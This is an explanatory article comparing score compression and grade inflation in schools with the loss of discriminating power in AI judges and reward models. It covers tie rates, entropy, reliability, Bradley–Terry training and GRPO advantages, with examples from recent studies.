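# Loss of discriminating power in AI judges and reward models, compared with grade inflation in schools and workplaces

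## What scores are for and how AI evaluators are trained

An evaluator is a person or system that scores work, such as a teacher, a manager, or an AI system that grades another AI system's output. Its discriminating power is how well its scores separate better work from worse. Evaluators lose discriminating power when their scores bunch together, often near the top of the scale. Schools have argued for decades about this problem, which they call grade inflation, and employers see it in annual performance ratings. It now matters to AI developers too, because they use scores from other models to train and test their systems.

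In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three language models review 50 papers from ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference that had accepted 21 of them and rejected 29. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, gave the accepted papers an average of 8.00 and the rejected papers 8.03. The standard deviations were 0.32 and 0.19, so almost every paper got an 8. Human reviewers gave the accepted papers an average of 5.18 and the rejected papers 3.65.

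*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) simulates a venue that accepts the best-rated 27.4% of submissions, which was ICLR's actual acceptance rate that year. At that rate, a programme chair would need to choose about 14 of the 50 papers, and Llama's scores alone would give no way to choose them. Part of the gap in the human scores is built in, because the conference bases its decisions on those same human reviews. But Llama's scores also had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the papers' average human scores.

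Other AI reviewers are better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. In the same experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 7.29 for accepted papers and 6.41 for rejected ones, a gap a bit over half the size of the human one. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) covers 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, and all three of its models rated the accepted ones higher. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) has the largest comparison, with 8,015 papers. Its two AI reviewers were more generous than humans, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 against 4.3, but their scores still helped distinguish accepted from rejected papers. When one accepted and one rejected paper were compared at random, the accepted paper had the higher AI score about 71% of the time and the higher human score about 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

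How much a loss of information matters depends on what the scores are used for. *Assessments in Education* (Sievertsen, 2022), a review of the economics of school assessment, describes how grades inform students and teachers about progress and how schools and employers use them to sort people. This sorting also gives students a reason to work. Scores of AI output have the same uses. Developers sort models when they compare them on a benchmark, and they use scores as an incentive when they train a model on them. This incentive is very direct because the scores determine how the model's parameters change.

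### Reward models and judges

AI developers use two main kinds of evaluator. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number for the response's quality. A judge is a language model that gives its score or verdict in text, often after writing out its reasoning.

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, a user's query and two answers and asked which answer was better. They asked four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. They kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and trained a network to give the preferred answer the higher score.

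The standard training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, write it as follows, where R is the reward model's score for a response:

probability that A is preferred to B = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each response has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded preferences. The formula uses only the gap, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and adding a constant to every score would not change the fit.

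A judge can be an ordinary language model instructed to write a critique and then give a score, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. The line between judges and reward models is a little blurred, because some developers sell "generative reward models" that in practice work like judges. These models write a critique, and a program extracts the score from it.

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so with 22,000 pairs of responses in which they already knew which was better. For mathematics problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. For everyday requests, a model wrote the worse response by answering a distorted version of the request, so the response missed the point of the original. The judge reasoned in writing and named the better response. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. Judges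 often favour whichever response comes first, so one version of the reward required a correct verdict with the responses in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores one response at a time, from 0 to 10. They rewarded it when it gave the better response in a pair the higher score. The size of the gap didn't affect the reward, so scores of 9 and 2 earned no more than scores of 7 and 6.

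### How a policy model learns from scores

The model in training is the policy model. A widely used method for training it on an evaluator's scores is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

1. The policy model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. DeepSeek used 64 per prompt in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*.
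2. The evaluator scores each response.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group and computes an "advantage".
4. The program changes the policy model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other terms in the method keep each change small.

The advantage has a short formula:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

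If four responses score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The policy model becomes more likely to write responses like the fourth and less likely to write responses like the first.

If all four responses score 8, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy model learns nothing from the prompt, even if one response was much better than the others. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when a checker marks answers right or wrong, the strength of the update from a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's marks. The update is strongest when half the answers are right and falls to zero when all the marks are the same.

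Near-ties cause a different problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every score in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. A small gap therefore has the same effect as a large one. With scores of 8, 8, 8 and 8.1, the last response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. This is right if the extra tenth of a point reflects real quality, but if it is noise, the policy model gets a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction.

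Two later variants change this step. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the response scored 8.1 would get an advantage of only 0.075. DAPO discards groups whose scores are all equal. If the evaluator gives the same score to responses of different quality, neither variant can recover the difference.

### Inflation and compression

Inflation is a rise in the average score without a matching rise in quality. Compression is a narrowing of the range of scores in use, so different work gets the same or nearly the same score. Only compression destroys information, though people often treat the two as one fault.

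Adding one point to scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 makes them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The order and the gaps stay the same, and anyone who knows about the extra point can subtract it. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, provides a real example. Its three judges differed in strictness, but each was equally strict with all the models, so the ranking of the models did not change.

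When scores have a fixed maximum, raising them all can erase differences between them. Adding two points to scores of 7, 8, 9 and 10 on a ten-point scale gives 9, 10, 10 and 10. Three pieces of work that used to differ are now tied, and no later correction can separate them. Sievertsen points out that prices can rise without limit, but grades can rise only until everyone has the best one. For that reason, some economists prefer the term "grade compression", though Sievertsen notes that it doesn't indicate whether grades bunch at the top or the bottom.

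AI judges can compress the scale without inflating scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares AI judges with human graders of writing. The judges mostly scored below the human labels, and when the human label rose by one level, their scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level on average. Some narrowing is normal for any noisy grader, but these judges narrowed the scale by more than the noise of a single human rater would explain.

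An evaluator can also leave much of a scale unused. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), a language model's scores for a set of academic articles ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, with a mean of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the articles' true quality were spread evenly from 1 to 10, those scores would compress nine points of quality into 3.6. With scores in steps of 0.1, two articles would need to differ in quality by about a quarter of a point to reliably receive different scores.

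Recent models still score generously. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), since revised to include models from 2026, compares AI scores of simulated counselling sessions with those of an expert panel. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 all scored above the panel on two measures, by 0.93 to 1.93 points. Higher scores alone do not show that the models were worse at telling good sessions from bad ones.

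The level of a score can depend on little more than the numbering of the scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical scale on which judges scored the same answers, then converted the results to a common range. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-3 as judge, 86.1% of scores moved by more than 20 points, compared with 45.1% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Yet the two versions were about equally good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

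### Fixed standards and rank

Scoring is criterion-referenced when the evaluator compares work with a fixed standard that everyone could meet. The review form in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, works this way, with a written description for each score. A 6, for instance, means a technically solid paper of moderate-to-high impact with no major concerns. Nothing in that description stops every submission from earning a 6. (The form does ask reviewers to use the borderline score of 5 "sparingly", which is a mild limit on how often it may appear.)

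Norm-referenced scoring rates work by its position relative to other work. For example, only ten runners can finish in the top ten, however fast they all are. The simulated venue that keeps the best-rated 27.4% is norm-referenced, and so is GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage that GRPO calculates for each completion as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers".

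Many systems score each item against a standard and then compare the scores. A reviewer scores each paper against written descriptions, and then the venue ranks the papers by score. A judge scores each response on its merits, and then GRPO compares that score with the scores of other responses in its group. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't affect these comparisons, but ties do, because items with equal scores can't be ranked against each other. If the pass mark is fixed, however, raising every score by a point lets some weak work pass, even though the order of the scores is unchanged.

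### Four places where differences vanish

Scores can stop showing differences in quality for four reasons. The work may have become similar in quality, the evaluator may be unable to detect the differences, the scale may have no room to record them, or the evaluator may have a reason not to report them.

Similar work should get similar scores. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had a panel of nine judges score 42 AI systems on four sets of test questions. On two of the sets, differences between the systems accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation in scores. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten current frontier models, the share fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets. The judges and scoring instructions stayed the same, so the fall came from the narrower field. The questions also contributed to the low shares, since they separated even the wider field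 so little.

An evaluator may also miss real differences. Son and colleagues had language models judge correct and incorrect solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions was much smaller, though not zero, on problems that the judging model could rarely solve itself. Two of the judges, both Qwen models from Alibaba, scored more than half of the wrong solutions above the average score they gave for that problem. The researchers also examined 112 wrong solutions that another judge had scored above average and their own alternative method had scored below average. Of these, 71% lacked steps that a reader would need to check the argument, and had apparently scored well with the judge because they looked polished.

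Sometimes an evaluator sees a difference that the scale cannot record, most obviously between two pieces of work that both get the top mark. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), language models rated their own confidence out of 10, and 37.3% of the ratings were a full 10. The ratings were better at separating right answers from wrong ones on tasks where they were more spread out, with a modest correlation of 0.32. This does not prove that the limit at 10 was the cause, since a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones may also rate them all alike. A scale with too few steps also hides differences. Sievertsen recounts that Harvard's faculty replaced percentage marks with five broad groups in the 1880s to reduce competition for marks.

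The last possibility is that evaluators have a motive to give high scores. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) argue that an evaluator has its own interests, which may conflict with what society wants from the evaluation. Grade inflation is one of their main examples. Higher grades please students and may bring a university better teaching evaluations and larger alumni donations, but outsiders who rely on the grades lose out. Sievertsen cites consistent evidence from Sweden, where grades rose more in municipalities where schools competed harder for pupils. A teacher in such a school may know which of two essays is better and still give both an A.

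The scores alone rarely show which of these has happened. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had a judge score AI-written rationales for Romanian bills from 1 to 5. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, the judge gave a 4 for coverage of the arguments in 97% of 75 evaluations. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge gave all 15 AI-written solutions the same score on one dimension, which left the correlation with human grades undefined.

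The Romanian rationales may have been equally thorough, in which case there is nothing to fix. If they differed but the judge didn't detect the differences, a finer scale would only add decimals to the same score of 4. If the judge detected differences too small for a five-point scale to record, a finer scale would show them. Finding out which explanation is right requires scoring the same rationales again by another method.

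## How lost information is measured

The quickest checks for bunching need only a list of scores. One is the ceiling share:

ceiling share = number of items with the top score / number of items

Sievertsen gives an example from the United Kingdom, where the share of students with the highest class of degree rose from 15.7% in 2011 to 37.9% in 2021. Such a rise is a reason to look further, but it could mean that students got better or that marking got easier. The ceiling share also misses bunching below the top. The judge that scored rationales for Romanian bills gave a 4 out of 5 in 97% of its evaluations, so its ceiling share was at most 3%.

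A histogram of a judge's scores shows bunching anywhere on the scale. Son and colleagues drew one for each model they used to judge mathematical solutions. Scores from two GPT-OSS models (open models from OpenAI) covered most of the ten-point scale, while scores from two Qwen models clustered near 10.

### Ties

The tie rate is the share of pairs of different items that get equal scores. For n items, of which n_k have the score k:

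tie rate = Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / n(n − 1)

In a large set, the share of pairs that tie is very close to Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of items with score k. Hankins (2008), in *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, gives an example with ten people and two five-point scales. On one scale they score 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so 8 of the 45 pairs tie (18%). On the other, eight people score 1, one scores 3 and one scores 5, so 28 pairs tie (62%).

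Ties can have different causes, and the tie rate does not distinguish between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave identical scores to 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. The researchers then took 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was better and showed GPT-5 the two responses side by side. It picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time, so most of the ties had come from rounding.

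*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare search results side by side from the start, and they still declared ties in about 24% to 45% of cases. They treated an unacceptable passage as equal to the best one nearly a third of the time. Rounding can't explain that, so these models were probably missing real differences. (A tie can also be correct, and some reward models err the other way by giving different scores to equally good responses.)

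Common correlation figures can hide ties. Kendall's τ measures how far two sets of scores agree on the order of items, and it has two main versions:

τ_a = (C − D) / N

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs, C is the number that both sets put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in each set. Suppose one judge ties 90 of 100 pairs and orders the other 10 correctly, while a second judge orders 65 correctly and 35 wrongly. If the true ranking has no ties, τ_a is 0.10 for the first judge and 0.30 for the second. But the first judge has the higher τ_b, 0.32 compared with 0.30, despite tying most of the pairs.

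*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring formats for selecting training data. With a yes-or-no verdict, the top score was tied in 77% to 78% of prompts, so most selections were random. The yes-or-no format ranked best by τ_b and worst by τ_a.

A stricter count treats every tie as a miss. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, by this count, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher only 50.1% of the time on a five-point scale. The smaller InternLM2.5 20B did so 16.9% of the time.

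### Score entropy and mutual information

Score entropy measures how spread out an evaluator's scores are across different items:

score entropy = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy, measured in bits, is zero if every item gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common, which gives 2.32 bits on a five-point scale. The scores for the Romanian rationales have an entropy of about 0.2 bits. A long scale may add little information. Gondara and colleagues found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, or 2.8 to 3.6 bits, compared with 6.7 bits if all 101 scores were equally common.

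Verdict entropy uses the same formula but measures how much a judge's answer varies when it judges the same item again. Low verdict entropy is usually good because it means the judge is consistent. But a judge that gives every item the same label is also perfectly consistent, and its labels don't distinguish between items. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how judges react to changes in their instructions, therefore also reports the entropy of each judge's decisions across items. The lowest value among its 25 judges was 0.881 bits on a choice between two answers, close to the 1 bit of an even split, so none of them was giving the same label to every item.

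The trouble with score entropy is that noise raises it as easily as information does. Mutual information separates the two by subtracting the spread that remains among items of the same quality:

mutual information = score entropy − average score entropy within each quality level

The two can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, half of the work in a class is good and half is ordinary, and each piece either gets an A or doesn't. The teacher first gives an A to 45% of the good work and 3% of the ordinary work, and later grades more generously.

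| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Good work that gets an A | 45% | 80% |
| Ordinary work that gets an A | 3% | 40% |
| All work that gets an A (ceiling share) | 24% | 60% |
| Tie rate | 64% | 52% |
| Score entropy | 0.80 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Average entropy within each quality level | 0.59 bits | 0.85 bits |
| Mutual information with quality | 0.20 bits | 0.12 bits |

Entropy rises and the tie rate improves because a 60–40 split is more even than a 24–76 split. Yet the grades now carry about 40% less information about quality, and the share of A-graded work that is good has fallen from 94% to 67%. A wider spread of scores therefore doesn't prove that they carry more information. (The figures are rounded.)

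How much this loss matters depends on how the grades are used. Someone who calls all A work good and everything else ordinary would be right 71% of the time at first and 70% later. The loss would matter much more to someone picking a few prizewinners from among the A's. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes how, for two equally common classes, mutual information limits the best attainable accuracy without determining it exactly. With 0.20 bits, that accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 76%.

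Mutual information does not show whether a judge's scores rise or fall with quality. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), a judge scored peer reviews without access to the context they were based on, and consistently rated low-effort and strategic reviews above faithful ones. Such scores can have high mutual information with quality, because a reader who knew they were inverted could reverse them, but a policy model trained on them would learn to write worse reviews.

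### Why rules with spread-out ratings were less accurate

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a strong link between the entropy of real scores and their accuracy. ENCORE is a method for combining ratings on several safety rules into a single reward. The researchers took about 70,000 pairs of responses in which people had marked their preferred one, and had Llama 3 70B rate every response from 0 to 1 on ten rules, such as not stereotyping people. For each rule, they computed the entropy of the ratings and how accurately the ratings picked out the preferred response.

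The rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined. Each figure is based on only ten rules. The longer version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), repeats the test with a smaller rating model and a larger dataset and finds −0.94 with ten rules and −0.89 with twenty.

A high-entropy rule uses each rating about equally often. Li and colleagues suggest that such a rule therefore behaves like random guessing, but a perfect evaluator would also use each rating equally often if the quality of the responses were spread evenly. Their proof that training gives high-entropy rules almost no weight assumes that such a rule does not rate better responses higher, which is the point at issue.

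More likely, the extra entropy in these ratings was mostly noise, because many of the rules are irrelevant to many conversations. One rule the researchers single out for its high entropy is that the response should condemn violence. This rule is irrelevant to most answers, so a judge could reasonably give them a 0, a 0.5 or a 1. This variation raises entropy without adding information about which response people prefer, much as the generous teacher's A's did.

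ENCORE then weights each rule in proportion to e^(−entropy/2), so rules with low entropy count for more. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, this raised accuracy from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, overall accuracy rose more, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

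Under this weighting, a rule that gave every response the same score would have zero entropy and get the largest weight, but it would contribute nothing to the ranking. The longer version of the paper calls this unlikely with a capable judge, and adds that constant scores might reflect a confident and correct judgement. But constant scores do occur, as on one dimension of the German legal benchmark. The correlation is good evidence about these safety rules, but it gives little reason to prefer low entropy in general.

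### Reliability

To tell real differences from noise without knowing the true quality, an evaluator has to score the same items more than once. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the items become more alike, so that the standard deviation of true quality halves to 0.5 while the error stays the same, reliability falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, even though the evaluator is as precise as before.

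Reliability depends on both the evaluator and the set of items being evaluated. Matheson (2019), in *We need to talk about reliability*, gives the example of a bathroom scale, which can easily tell a brick from a feather but can't detect small differences between bricks from the same factory. Similarly, a judge with a reliability of 0.8 on a mixed set of responses may have a much lower reliability on 16 responses by one policy model to one prompt. Matheson cites a common convention for psychological scales, which requires a reliability of at least 0.7 for basic research and 0.9 for important decisions about individuals.

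Psychologists have argued about whether a count of ties could do this job. Hankins proposed Ferguson's δ, which is the share of untied pairs, rescaled so that an even spread over all q possible scores gives 1:

δ = (1 − Σ p_k²) / (1 − 1/q)

On Hankins's two five-point scales, δ is 0.925 and 0.425. Norman (2008), in *Discrimination and reliability*, objected with an invented case in which one person steps on two scales ten times each. The old scale reads 100 kilograms every time, so δ is 0. The new one displays grams and gives ten different readings, so δ is 1, even though the differences are all error because it is the same person throughout. Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, added that δ depends heavily on who takes the test. One depression questionnaire had a δ of 0.295 among employees, most of whom had no symptoms, and 0.977 among patients with depressive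 symptoms.

The critics are right that δ alone can't measure discriminating power. *The reliability of the twelve-item general health questionnaire (GHQ-12) under realistic assumptions* compares three ways of scoring the same answers. The method with the widest spread (δ of 0.97) had the lowest reliability (0.53), and the one with the narrowest spread (δ of 0.63) had the highest (0.87).

Still, Hankins was right that reliable scores can leave many people tied. Cutting an eight-question numeracy test to its four most consistent questions raised its reliability from 0.76 to 0.85 but lowered δ from 0.92 to 0.56, so it makes sense to look at both figures.

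An evaluator can also be reliable without measuring quality. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives an example in which raters can judge an essay by its writing or simply by its length, which is unrelated to its quality. Raters who judge by length agree perfectly, and their ratings share a full bit of information, while the ratings of those who assess the writing share only about a third of a bit.

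### Discrimination and severity

Item response theory, which test designers use to analyse exam questions, separates how sharply an evaluator distinguishes work from how strict it is. One version for scores on a scale is the graded response model:

probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the item, which the model estimates from the scores. The threshold β_k is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, and α is the discrimination parameter. With α = 1, an item one unit below β_k has a 27% chance of scoring k or higher, and an item one unit above has a 73% chance. With α = 3, the chances are 5% and 95%. When α is low, good and bad work therefore get similar scores.

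Rasch models handle strictness directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the version for several raters:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

In this formula, θ is the ability of the person or the quality of the work, δ is the difficulty of the task (unrelated to Ferguson's δ), λ is the rater's severity and τ_k is the threshold for score k. If one rater's severity is 1 unit higher than another's, the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores are divided by 2.7. Human and AI raters can be measured on the same scale. The formula has no α, so it assumes that all raters distinguish better work from worse equally well and differ only in severity.

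A fall in severity is inflation, and rank correlations can miss it, as they missed the large differences in severity among AI judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). Once nearly all the work clears the top threshold, though, the scores can't distinguish better work from worse, even if α is high. Exam questions show the same pattern. In *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, questions best separated stronger from weaker students when about 58% of students answered correctly, and very easy questions separated them less well. Estimating discrimination takes a lot of data. When the researchers split the answers to each question in half, the discrimination estimates from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.15.

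Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied the graded response model to seven AI judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They estimated α and the thresholds separately for each version but held the quality of each item constant across all four. The first phase of the diagnosis checks whether a judge's measurements stay stable across the versions and whether its reliability reaches 0.7. A second phase compares the judge with human raters.

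No judge passed the first phase on every criterion. All seven had low reliability (0.34 to 0.53) on the yes-or-no question of whether a line of dialogue was understandable. For other qualities of dialogue, switching from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability to 0.90 or more, and a seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain.

The judges of AI-generated images had high reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. The judges were apparently not measuring what people meant by image quality.

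The method is difficult to apply to judges that bunch their scores. A judge that uses all five points of a scale has four thresholds to estimate, but one that only gives 3, 4 or 5 has two, because there are no 1s or 2s from which to estimate the others. The α and thresholds of two such judges are not comparable, so Choi and colleagues compare the inferred quality values, θ, instead.

One way to compare a judge with humans is to measure the gap in θ between items with the judge's highest score and items with its lowest, then divide it by the same gap for humans. The calculation uses the lowest score the judge actually gave, so if that was a 3, the ratio doesn't show that the bottom of the scale went unused. As a precaution, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which fits Rasch models to ratings of summaries, checks that both human and AI raters used all five scores.

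### Which measures need an outside standard

Most of these measures can be computed from scores alone, though some need several scores for each item.

| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Ceiling share, tie rate, score entropy | One score per item |
| Reliability | At least two scores per item, from repeated scoring or several raters |
| Discrimination parameter (α) | Scores for the same items from several raters or several versions of the instructions |
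| Rater severity | Scores from several raters who share some items |
| Mutual information with quality, accuracy on pairs | Known quality, or human ratings in its place |

Severity estimated this way is relative. It can show that one judge is stricter than another, but not which of them is right.

For a mathematics problem the true quality may be known, because the final answer is right or wrong. For essays, summaries and peer reviews, human ratings usually have to stand in for it, and they contain errors too. Matheson gives the standard formula for the effect:

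observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If a judge has a reliability of 0.8 and the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between them would be about 0.63 even if both measured exactly the same quality. A modest correlation with human scores may therefore be due as much to unreliable human ratings as to the judge's shortcomings.

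Expert ratings can also help show where information is lost. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models as the models scored summaries. The researchers trained simple predictors of the experts' ratings on a few dozen features of those activations. The predictions usually agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did, so some of the information was present in the models but missing from their scores.

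## How reward models come to give nearly equal scores

A reward model can output almost any number, so its scores have no maximum to cluster at. When the scores are nearly equal, the cause is usually the preference data or the Bradley–Terry rule used in training.

Suppose a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, and let d be the gap between their scores, R(A) − R(B). Averaged over those raters, the training loss for the pair is:

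loss = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

Training changes d in whichever direction lowers the loss. The slope of the loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) equals p, which gives:

best gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the best gap between the two scores is 0.41. The gap is zero at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 4.60 at 99%.

The gap therefore reflects how many raters prefer A, which can differ from how much better A is. If two essays are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, so the gap that best fits their choices is large even though the difference in quality is trivial. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the assumption that normally links agreement to quality. Each rater judges both responses with some personal bias and picks the one they score higher. If the biases are independent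 and follow a Gumbel distribution with the same spread, the share of raters who prefer A follows the Bradley–Terry formula, and bigger differences in quality produce bigger majorities. The two essays violate the independence assumption because a rater's bias would be almost the same for both.

### Disagreement that looks like equal quality

If raters see no difference between two responses, A and B, and choose at random, about half will choose A. If A is short and B is detailed, and half the raters strongly prefer each, half will also choose A. In both cases, the reward model fits the raters' choices best by giving the two responses equal scores.

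Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' scores. They trained one reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each response and another on only the majority's choice. The first produced smaller gaps. Majority labels record a 60–40 split the same way as a unanimous choice, so the second model had no information about the disagreement.

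Their alternative predicts two numbers for each response, an average quality r and a standard deviation s that shows how much opinions of it vary. The probability that raters prefer A is then:

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like σ, turns any number into a probability. Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels to each response, one for whether it meets a low standard and one for whether it meets a high standard.

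For example, if the bars are at −1 and 1, and 84% of raters would place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high one, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. If 98% would place a second response above the low bar and 50% above the high one, its average is also 1 but its standard deviation is only 1, which means raters disagree less about it.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the MultiPref dataset, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which AI system supplied the extra labels. Predicting r and s without those labels gave 73.2%. Part of the gain may come from the extra labels, since the plain model had none. On a second benchmark, one version did slightly worse than the plain model (58.2% against 59.3%).

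Annotators of preference data often disagree about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. Apart from cases where annotators had only slight preferences, they disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, so most were not simple mistakes.

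The results also show that real reward models don't follow the formula closely. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's lowered the average predicted probability for the favoured response from 0.79 to 0.67 on MultiPref pairs that annotators agreed about, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The gaps shrank generally, but the models still favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones.

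A related reward model, trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5, behaved similarly. Its average gap was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on ties.

The formula gives the best score gap for a pair whose p the model has learned. A new pair has no labels, so the model must predict from the text alone whether people would disagree. Disagreement in the training data can therefore shrink the gap between two responses even when everyone would agree on which is better, while some disputed pairs keep large gaps.

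### Scores from different prompts

Bradley–Terry training compares only responses to the same prompt, so the overall level of scores can differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt as having its own Bradley–Terry model, with a single neural network used in place of all of them.

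A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a mathematical proof that scores 1. Scores pooled from many prompts can look well spread out even if the responses to each prompt are almost tied, so the measures in the previous section need to be applied to reward-model scores one prompt at a time. GRPO avoids the problem by subtracting the average score for each prompt.

### Noise, near-ties and penalties

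Wrong labels also shrink gaps. If raters press the wrong button 10% of the time, a preference shared by 99% of them shows up in the data as 89%. Developers may also use regularisation, a penalty for large scores or gaps, to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. The table shows the best gap in each case.

| Raters who prefer A | Best gap | With 10% of labels reversed | With a penalty of 0.05 × gap² |
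|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.59 |

The largest gaps shrink most, but A stays ahead in every row where most raters prefer it. Smaller gaps don't weaken GRPO's updates either. The danger is that a gap becomes smaller than the errors in the scores. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, a true gap of 0.41 comes out in the right order about 83% of the time, and a gap of 0.29 about 75% of the time. (A penalty can also reduce the errors, which is the reason for using one.)

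Near-ties are especially hard to learn because most pairs have only one label. If 60% of raters prefer A, a single label has a 40% chance of being B. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating such a share to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 93 labels for one pair.

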